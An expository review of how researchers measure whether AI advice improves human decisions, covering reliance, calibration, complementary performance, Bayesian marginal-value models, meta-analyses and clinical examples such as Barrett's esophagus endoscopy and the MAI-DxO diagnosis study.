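# Measuring Whether AI Helps People Decide: Metrics, User Expertise and Mixed-Initiative Systems

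## Human-AI decisions and the terms used to measure them

A human-AI decision is one in which a person sees an AI system's output, or exchanges information with the system, before the outcome is final. Radiologists make such decisions when software marks a suspicious spot on a scan, as do judges who look at a computed risk of reoffending before they set bail. Computer scientists, physicians, psychologists and economists evaluate these decisions by comparing them with what the person or the AI would have decided alone. They have not settled on one vocabulary, and some of their disagreements are about terminology.

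### One decision from start to finish

Barrett's esophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Endoscopists, the physicians who examine the gullet with a camera, judge whether the lining already contains neoplasia, meaning cancer or the abnormal growth that comes before it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in which 22 endoscopists judged videos of these examinations with and without an AI system.

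In a successful case, the endoscopist first watches a video and sees nothing wrong, which is the initial decision. The AI system then places a heatmap over one patch of the lining, which is in effect advice that the patch contains neoplasia. The endoscopist looks again and changes the diagnosis, which is the final decision. The change is correct because pathologists had already found neoplasia in tissue from the patient.

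*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Min Hun Lee, 2026) uses four symbols to distinguish these steps: y is the truth, h0 the person's initial decision, a the AI's advice and h1 the final decision. If 1 means neoplasia and 0 means none, the case above is y = 1, h0 = 0, a = 1, h1 = 1. The truth is often the hardest of the four to establish. Pathologists supplied it in this case, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. An evaluator then has to argue for some other standard.

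Accuracy is the share of cases in which a decision matches the truth. It can be measured for the initial decision, the advice and the final decision; for the final decision, it is the share of cases in which h1 = y. Roser and colleagues published enough detail to calculate all three. Their 1,034 judgments divide as follows.

| Initial decision (h0) | Advice (a) | Final decision (h1) | Judgments |
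|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 629 |
| right | right | wrong | 11 |
| right | wrong | right | 50 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 20 |
| wrong | right | right | 86 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 154 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 5 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 79 |

The endoscopists were right 710 times before they saw the advice (69%) and 770 times afterwards (74%). The AI was right 880 times (85%).

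Accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss as one error each, even though one may do more harm than the other. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a blood clot in the lung kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated patients. Missing a clot can therefore be fatal, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment with blood thinners.

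Many researchers hope for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either does alone (the accuracy of h1 exceeds that of both h0 and a). Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this synergy in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. The Barrett's trial did not reach it, because accuracy with AI help was 74%, above the 69% people achieved alone but well below the AI's 85%. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) did find it in a stock-management task where people and a language model always started from a conventional algorithm's recommendation. People who also had the language model's help scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two working apart.

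Complementary performance is a demanding standard, but a team can meet it and still perform badly. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise this objection in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They also object that it can be checked only once the correct answers are known, and that it doesn't account for the resources used to gain the extra accuracy. An invented example in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the first objection. Blake classifies images with 50% accuracy and the AI with only 10%, but the AI's explanations let Blake tell every time whether its answer is right. Blake accepts the AI's answer in the 10% of cases where it is right and correctly classifies half of the remaining 90% alone. The team's accuracy is 55%, which is higher than either achieves alone, but it is still wrong almost half the time.

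### Trust, reliance and calibration

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still draws on, treats trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and here it means following the AI's advice. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Min Hun Lee notes that users who report little trust may still follow recommendations when they are short of time or when their organisation expects it.

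*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice when making decisions. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire like this gives some information about reliance, but not enough to replace a record of decisions.

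Reliance is clearest when the AI's advice differs from the person's initial decision. If the endoscopist's initial diagnosis and the AI's are both neoplasia, a final diagnosis of neoplasia doesn't show whether the endoscopist relied on the AI. In the Barrett's trial, one was initially right and the other wrong in 310 of the 1,034 judgments, and the endoscopist switched to the AI's diagnosis in 106 of those.

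Without a record of h0, the conclusion a person would have reached alone, even a very large study cannot separate reliance on AI from independent agreement. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for lung clots at a large academic health system. The radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. But hospital records hold the advice and the final diagnosis, not h0, so they don't distinguish a radiologist who had already spotted the clot from one who accepted the flag without looking. The rate at which radiologists rejected flags also fell, from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect learning or automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and agreement figures alone cannot distinguish the two.

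*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the most influential account of appropriate reliance: people should be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Overreliance is following the AI more than would give the best results, and underreliance is following it less. An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, recounted in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how severe overreliance can be. Radiologists were given suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose its errors, so the figures show how people respond to bad advice but give little indication of how often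 they would receive it.

Judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct can give identical decisions different verdicts. Fok imagines two loan applications with the same details and the same AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice was "appropriate" once and "inappropriate" once, although no loan officer could have told the cases apart. Fok prefers to ask whether the AI was more likely to be right, given what the person could know beforehand. By this standard, a photographer who overrides automatic exposure in snow, where it often errs, is relying on the camera sensibly even if one override spoils the picture. This seems the fairer way to judge a person, but it is harder to apply because someone has to estimate those chances. Most studies compare the advice with the truth instead.

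*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found the concepts behind these labels still fragmented. By most accounts, a person who starts out wrong and switches to correct advice has relied on the AI appropriately, but Campagner and colleagues call this pattern "beneficial over-reliance". The combination of h0, a and h1 therefore identifies a pattern more reliably than its label does.

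Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model reads a set of scans with 80% confidence in each answer, about 80% of those answers are right. If only 60% are right, the model is overconfident. The same check works on people who state their confidence as a probability. The radiologists in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) did this for findings on chest X-rays. A radiologist who put the chance of a finding at 0.3 and decided against it counted as 70% confident in that decision.

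A person's trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how dependable the AI actually is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines trust as a psychological state of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. A result above a chosen threshold counts as over-trust, and a result below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust. The subtraction only makes sense if both estimates are on the same scale, which is hard to achieve with a questionnaire.

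A user's trust can match an AI's average accuracy without reflecting how that accuracy varies between cases. Suppose an AI is correct on 95% of sharp scans and 65% of blurred ones, with equal numbers of each. A radiologist who expects it to be correct 80% of the time on every scan is right about the average but doesn't know to be more careful with the blurred scans. This radiologist's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. In practice, researchers often don't measure trust as an attitude at all. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI, so a reported result about "trust" may be a result about behaviour.

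### Who acts and who decides

The Barrett's trial used the simplest arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides. In another version of this arrangement, studied in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI gave the first opinion on a mammogram and a human reader gave the second. Final accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a person read first, largely because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. However, the second readers corrected the AI more readily than they corrected colleagues. After a wrong first opinion, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion had come from the AI.

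Under deferral, the AI decides the cases it can handle and passes the hard ones to a person. Campagner and colleagues stress that only one of the two makes the judgment in any given case, whereas advice leaves two judgments that someone has to combine. The person may have no advice to accept or reject, and much depends on whether the AI passes on the right cases.

A person may also supervise an AI that acts on its own unless someone intervenes. Reliance then means not intervening, which is hard to distinguish from inattention. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

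In a mixed-initiative system, the person and the AI can each start an action, ask a question or hand over the task. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. The AI, unprompted, suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may reply that relieving the patient's acute pain matters more, or may realise that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription. The four symbols fit this exchange, with the first prescription as h0 and the second as h1. They fit less well when the conversation goes back and forth several times, because it then contains a series of provisional decisions and pieces of advice.

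Natarajan and colleagues use the example to distinguish two kinds of system. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI runs the process and people correct it, as when viewers tell a video service that a recommendation was inappropriate. The physician's case is what they call AI-in-the-loop, in which the AI is part of a human process that would exist without it. They argue that measures such as the AI's accuracy suit the video service, but that AI in the clinic should instead be judged by its effect on the physician's decisions and on patients.

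The distinction is useful, though real products do not always fit it. The lung-clot system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist, so it looks like AI inside a human process. But it also moves every flagged scan to the top of the reading queue without human approval. An evaluator who checked only the diagnoses would miss any effect of the reordering on patients further down the queue. Natarajan and colleagues accept that the two kinds of system nest inside each other, and it is probably best to apply their distinction task by task.

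### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

All of these measurements depend on which cases evaluators include. In-distribution data resemble the data developers used to build the model, while out-of-distribution data differ from them in some way that an evaluator should be able to state. Distribution shift is a change of this kind between the data used to build the model and the data it receives in use.

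The developers of the lung-clot system trained it on more than 15,000 scans of the type physicians order when they suspect a clot. A new scan of that type, from a similar patient with sudden breathlessness, is in-distribution. Physicians also find clots by accident, for instance on a chest scan meant to show how far a cancer has spread. Such a scan would be out-of-distribution for this system because the purpose of the imaging is different and the patient often has no symptoms of a clot. Accidental findings make up 15% to 30% of all lung-clot diagnoses. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues excluded them from their study and caution that their results may not apply to these cases.

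### What an evaluator asks

Evaluating AI assistance means asking whether decisions improved, what the improvement required, and whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. In the Barrett's trial, decisions improved by almost six percentage points over the endoscopists' own first judgments. Counts of right and wrong diagnoses don't measure the time, effort and money this took, including the work of checking the advice and repairing mistakes. The trial looks much less successful on reliance. In 240 judgments, the AI was right and the endoscopist was initially wrong, and the endoscopist stayed wrong in 154 of them.

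## Why a model's accuracy does not show whether it helps

A more accurate AI would have helped the endoscopists in the Barrett's trial only a little, because when they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 36% of the time. If the AI had always been right and they had responded to correct advice as they did in the trial, their final accuracy would have risen only from 74% to about 79%. This estimate is rough, since they might well have trusted a flawless AI more.

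### Two models and one user

A more accurate model can be less helpful than a less accurate one. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone and gets 80 right. Model P gets 90 right, the same 80 plus 10 of the 20 that the person gets wrong. Model Q gets only 80 right, but these include 18 of the 20 that the person gets wrong, along with 62 of the person's 80.

| Who is right | With model P | With model Q |
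|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 62 |
| Only the person | 0 | 18 |
| Only the AI | 10 | 18 |
| Neither | 10 | 2 |

A user who could always tell which answer was right would fail only on the cases in the bottom row, scoring 90 with P and 98 with Q. A user who always followed the AI would score 90 with P and 80 with Q, and would have done just as well without Q.

Most users fall in between. Q and the user disagree on 36 cases, and each is right in half of them. A user who settles a share s of those disagreements correctly gets 62 + 36s answers right, which is 80 for someone who guesses and 89 for someone who settles three quarters of them correctly. To beat the 90 that comes from always following P, the user has to settle more than 28 of the 36 correctly, or about 78%. Users don't need this skill with P, because P is right whenever it disagrees with them.

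### What the advice adds to what the person knows

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of counting into a general theory. H is everything the person knows about a case, and A is the AI's output. Results are measured by expected loss, the average penalty for the errors in a decision. Someone with no information about individual cases can do no better than make the same decision every time. The value of a signal S, written v(S), is how much the best possible use of S reduces expected loss compared with the best single decision for all cases.

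The AI's value on its own is v(A), and Amin and colleagues read rising benchmark scores as evidence that v(A) is rising. For a person who will see the advice, they argue, the quantity to look at is the marginal value of the AI's information:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

This is the value of having both sources minus the value of what the person had already.

Suppose each right answer in the example is worth one point. With P, the best policy is to follow the AI, which yields 90 points instead of 80, so P's marginal value is 10. Q's marginal value depends on what the user knows beyond their own yes-or-no answer. If the user can't tell which of their answers are less reliable, and errors fall evenly on the yes and no cases, the user and Q are equally likely to be right in each of their 36 disagreements, so Q adds nothing. If the user can tell which answer is right in every disagreement, Q adds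 18. An evaluator who only counts the cases where at least one of the two was right is therefore measuring the highest score they could reach together. In the Barrett's trial that maximum was 92%, because the endoscopist, the AI or both were right in 950 of the 1,034 judgments, but no endoscopist could be sure of reaching it.

The marginal value can also be larger than the AI's value on its own. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The physician and the AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. Because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones, a patient with a single flag has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If physicians treat only when the chance is above, say, 50%, neither flag on its own changes a decision, so each has no value alone. But if the two flags rest on separate evidence, together they raise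 the chance to 83.1%, and the physician treats the patient. The marginal value can also be smaller than the AI's value on its own. When an AI reads the same X-ray as an expert, its output may be accurate and valuable to a novice but add almost nothing to what the expert has already seen.

All of this assumes that the person uses the advice perfectly. Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for the difference:

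actual benefit = v(A | H) − penalty for using the advice badly

For squared error and similar measures of loss, the penalty is the average distance between the person's decisions and the best decisions anyone could make with the same information. Researchers who measure the loss from poor reliance divide this penalty further. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person decides worse with the AI than without it, even though its output contains real information. A perfect reasoner could never do worse with the AI, because they could always ignore its advice.

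### Counting the same evidence twice

One way to incur the penalty is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. In the rare disease example, suppose the AI's flag rests on the same test result as the physician's, so both always flag the same patients. The AI's flag then adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A physician who mistakes it for independent evidence will put the chance at 83.1% and start treatment. About 14 of every 15 patients treated would be healthy, and without the AI the physician would have treated none of them.

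Amin and colleagues measure shared evidence with an overlap coefficient, λ, the fraction of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If an AI's output draws on ten clues about a patient and the physician knows seven of them, λ is 0.7. In their model, the person has to estimate a number, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. They express the strength of each source as its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ0 be the precision of what everyone knows at the outset, τH that of the person's information and τA that of the AI's. The person's expected loss alone is 1/(τ0 + τH), and the AI's is 1/(τ0 + τA). A person who sees the advice and treats it as independent has an expected loss of

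1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA.

If the evidence were separate, the loss would be 1/T, and any loss above that comes from the overlap. The table gives the results of these formulas (lower is better) for three AI systems of increasing strength, with τ0 and τH both set to 1 and λ to 0.7.

| AI's precision (τA) | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Person who uses the advice perfectly |
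|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.466 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.477 | 0.442 |

With the weakest AI, the person who double-counts does worse than with no AI, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. The advice has a marginal value of 0.011 (0.500 minus 0.489), but the penalty for double-counting is 0.025. With the middle AI, the person and the AI together do slightly better than either alone, which is complementarity. The strongest AI does best by itself, which Amin and colleagues call automation. A person who used its advice perfectly would still beat it, so in this model the only reason to remove the person is that they misuse the advice.

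When the overlap λ is below one half, the AI's output contains more new evidence than old, so even a weak AI helps a person who double-counts. Above a certain level of overlap (0.75 with the values in the table), no AI is both strong enough to help the person and weak enough that adding the person still helps. The best arrangement then switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone once the AI becomes the better of the two.

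Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it. That conclusion depends on strong simplifications. The person in the model knows exactly how accurate the AI is and makes only one kind of mistake. Overlap stays the same from one generation of AI to the next because newer systems are assumed to draw more evidence from the same pool. Amin and colleagues accept that new sensors would change the overlap, as would physicians focusing on evidence the AI lacks. They also leave measuring λ in real settings to future work, so although the model explains how accurate advice can do harm, a hospital can't yet use it to determine which of the three regimes it is in.

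### Training a model for its user

If the most accurate model isn't always the most useful, developers might train for usefulness directly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tried this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). They assumed a user who sees the AI's recommendation and confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and works out the case alone. In their main tests, a correct decision earned one point, a wrong one lost a point, and working alone lost half a point for the effort. The simulated user was always right when working alone, so earned 0.5 points on each of those cases.

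Such a user benefits from accepting advice only when the AI is at least 75% confident. Below that threshold, the AI's accuracy makes no difference because the user rejects the advice. A developer can therefore give up accuracy on these cases if doing so produces more answers that are both confident and correct.

On hospital records, a conventional linear model predicted patient deaths with 88.1% accuracy and gave an expected team payoff of 0.694. Retraining the model for the team lowered its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raised the expected payoff to 0.760. On a set of credit applications, the conventional model was 73% accurate, but the expected team payoff was 0.487, less than the 0.5 the user could get by ignoring the model.

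These results are weaker than they look. They measure expected payoff, which gives a model credit according to the probability it assigned to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues also calculated the payoff from the decisions that actually turned out right or wrong, and by this measure the retrained models did worse than the conventional ones in all eight comparisons on real data. On the hospital records, the payoff fell from 0.8 to 0.765. The 73% accurate credit model, which had looked worse than useless, had a payoff of 0.575. Bansal and colleagues report this mismatch but could not remove it. The experiments also involved no people, so they did not test whether real users would stick to a 75% rule. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that the most accurate model need not be the best teammate, but the experiments give developers little reason to accept lower accuracy.

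### What happened when people used the advice

Experiments with people provide much better evidence. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their plan in advance and included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the resulting 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

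People with AI help did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An evaluator who compares assisted people only with unassisted people would report a success in many cases where the AI alone would have done better.

The averages combine two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for several tasks and kept the AI's accuracy fixed at 73%.

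| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's accuracy is identical in both rows, yet it produced complementary performance on birds and not on hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the percentages would look much the same if people and the AI shared fewer mistakes on birds than on hotel reviews.

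People working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but did better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, though the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Explanations and confidence scores, which many researchers had hoped would help, made no significant difference. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is not a reliable predictor of how a particular system will perform.

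One objection to these findings is that participants did not have a fair chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants afterwards whether their decisions were right. Combined results were somewhat better in experiments that gave this feedback. Explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they did not. Because the experiments differed in many other ways, the reanalysis suggests, but does not establish, that feedback caused these differences. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 2024 averages as a fixed limit on what people can do with AI.

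Another objection is that most of those experiments used AI systems older than the current generative ones. In October 2026, the same three researchers reported a new analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covered 420 papers, nearly all of them not in the earlier analysis. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap widely, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 when the outlying experiments are removed.

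Only 54 of the roughly 450 experiments measured how well the AI did alone. The rest can show that people did better with AI, but not whether they did better than the AI would have done alone. The automated method also risks errors. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a separate AI agent disagreed with 17% of the inclusion decisions it audited, mostly because it could not open the full text. Small experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed work, so their results lag behind the newest models.

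Still, two collections of experiments that share almost no papers, one on mostly older AI and one on generative AI, show the same pattern. The stock-management experiment in which people and a language model together outperformed either alone looks like an exception.

### When the AI is far ahead

Accuracy still matters. *AutoAnalysis* found that the best predictor of whether AI improved on people's unaided performance was whether the person or the AI was better alone, and people gained more when the AI was better. A more accurate AI also leaves less room for a person to improve on it. If an AI is right in 95% of cases, a person can add at most five percentage points, and can lose far more than that by overriding it carelessly. When accuracy is high enough, it becomes reasonable to choose the most accurate model and ask whether a person should be involved in the decision at all.

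Medical diagnosis may be approaching that point. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and settle on one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, describes the test, which used simulated consultations based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician or an AI system questions the simulated patient, requests tests and names a diagnosis when ready. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and releases only the information requested.

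Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the early version of the study put its 21 physicians at a disadvantage by giving them no access to textbooks or colleagues. Those physicians scored 20%, against the system's 85.5%. The published study addresses part of this objection. 박 (2026) gives the new results in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. The system diagnosed 83% of cases correctly, compared with 22% for physicians without reference material and 36% for physicians with textbooks and web searches. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

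A gap of 47 percentage points leaves little room for a physician's judgment. If both percentages held for the same 100 cases, the physician could be right where the system was wrong in at most 17 of them, and the system would then be right where the physician was wrong in 64. A physician with no special insight into the system's errors who overrode it whenever they disagreed would do a great deal of damage.

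The study does not show how well physicians would do with the system, because it scored physicians and AI separately. A physician with access to MAI-DxO might score 83% by deferring to it, more by catching some of its errors, or less by rejecting good advice. The physicians were also generalists, and 박 reports a criticism from the technology outlet TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. The physicians got their information from the same Gatekeeper as the system and could not see a patient. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the test removed much of the evidence that a physician might have had and an AI might not.

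According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not show how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If the study compares physicians with the system, physicians without it and the system alone, it will show far more about clinical use than a slightly higher score on the simulated cases would.

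### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers want this kind of comparison to become routine. In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. For example, many people might each complete a writing or coding task with one of several AI models, and the evaluator would then compare the results. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that such tests would be more realistic and would measure qualities like helpfulness directly, which tests without people cannot do.

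A year later, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues went further in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They argue that the current focus on AI that outperforms people on its own carries an implicit goal of replacing them, and that testing people and AI together would steer developers toward systems that complement human abilities. A reader may reject this claim about where the industry ought to go, but a hospital with no view on the future of work still needs to know whether its physicians will diagnose better with a given product.

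The practical objections to testing models with users are harder to dismiss. A developer can run a model on thousands of test questions overnight, but recruiting even a few dozen radiologists is expensive and takes months. People also differ in skill and effort, and they learn as they go, so a second group may not reproduce the first group's result. Developers replace their models so quickly that by the time a careful trial ends, the product it tested may no longer be on sale. A company choosing between ten candidate models can't run ten clinical trials, so a standalone test is the sensible choice for early screening.

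Once an evaluator has recorded people's initial decisions on a fixed set of cases, though, anyone can run a new model on the same cases and count the ones it gets right that people got wrong. This takes little more work than an accuracy test and would show the difference between P and Q, as long as the cases still resemble those people face. The evaluator can then save the expensive trials, which show how people respond to the advice, for the few models that look promising.

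## Choosing metrics with the people who will use or be affected by the AI

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but the people affected usually consider some errors worse than others. A radiologist, a patient and a hospital manager can accept the same trial results and still disagree about which of two systems did better. Before comparing systems, an evaluator has to find out what each of these people needs and choose metrics that measure it.

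Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* gives the example of PeopleLens, smart glasses that use sound to let blind children know who is near them and where. Its developers combined a leading model for locating people with a face-recognition model that had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests. On realistic footage, in which people did not always face the camera, the combined system recognised only 10% of them.

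The developers used ten metrics and found two especially valuable. One was the time between a person coming into view and the child hearing that person's name, because the glasses were meant to let a child say hello first. The other was the number of false identifications that lasted three or more frames in a row, because the system corrected shorter ones itself. Missed faces mattered less, since a child could often correct them by looking up. Hearing the name of someone who had already left was much more confusing. The accuracy of the two models could not have shown how much each kind of error mattered to the child.

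### What people know and what they need

*Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes users, who work with the system directly, from AI practitioners, who design and deploy it, and decision subjects, who are affected by the decisions. For example, a physician is a user and the patient is a decision subject. Regulators and the organisation responsible for the decision also have a stake.

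People in the same role can need different things from an AI. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, point out that doctors and patients both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model but need different explanations of its output. They also object to ranking everyone on one scale from novice to expert, and instead divide knowledge into formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by practice with tools) and personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the setting where people use the system, including the wider society.

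Suresh and colleagues then list people's needs separately, such as improving a model, justifying an action to someone else or contesting a decision. A patient, a lawyer and an activist may all want to contest a decision. A nurse who knows nothing about machine learning may be the best person to notice a model's mistakes.

People choosing metrics often need to ask only whether someone knows the subject, the task and the AI system. A cardiologist may know a lot about blood clots but seldom read scans for them, and may not know which scans a particular AI system gets wrong.

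A radiologist who reads these scans all day may want to clear the routine ones faster and get a second look at rare or faint clots. The evaluator can measure the time per scan and the share of the radiologist's misses that the system catches. A trainee who can't yet recognise a bad suggestion needs protection from it, so the evaluator should measure how often trainees end up wrong when the AI is wrong. Users also differ in how well they know the system. Someone who knows that a model fails on blurred scans can work around this, but someone new to the system needs a warning, and the evaluator should test whether the warning works.

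Knowledge of the subject changes what people think a good answer should contain. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services to write criteria for judging a language model's answers. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. The experts generally wrote criteria to prevent misconceptions, while the lay users cared more about whether they could understand an answer and act on it. An evaluator who consulted only the dietitians could therefore approve a system that gives correct advice that lay users can't understand.

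The person affected by a decision may have none of this expertise and still have the most to lose. A loan applicant wants the same treatment as similar applicants and a way to challenge a refusal. An evaluator can compare error rates between groups of applicants, count how many challenges lead to a proper review, and measure how long a correction takes.

Decision subjects may also care about how a result is reached. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine themselves as patients while they watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan. The scan always succeeded in the end, but people thought less of the technician after an error, even when an AI system had caught it. A metric based only on the final result would not capture that reaction.

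### Who gains from AI help

Novices have the most room to improve, so we would expect them to gain most from AI help, and some studies of clinicians fit this. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, the accuracy of professors and residents ranged from 54.4% to 78.7% without AI and from 86.6% to 93.8% with it. The gap between the best and the worst shrank from 24 percentage points to 7. *Bridging the experience gap* reports that junior anaesthesiologists averaged 62 alone and 86 with a language model, close to the 92 that senior colleagues scored. That comparison doesn't show whether the seniors would have gained from the model too.

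The pattern is much weaker across the research as a whole. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Six found that AI improved performance more for non-experts, two found that it helped experts more, and nine found similar effects on both. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and the studies defined expertise differently. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging, neither junior nor senior radiologists improved significantly with AI.

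One of the most careful tests of who benefits from AI, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists. Some radiologists improved with AI and others got worse. Contrary to expectation, years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging, experience with AI tools and skill without AI did not predict which radiologists improved.

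Yu and colleagues also showed that an evaluator could easily have concluded the opposite. A radiologist who misjudges several X-rays through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading of them, even if the AI contributes nothing, while one who had good luck will probably do worse. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, the radiologist who scored worse at first appears to have gained more from the AI. When the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.36 points of extra improvement. When they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

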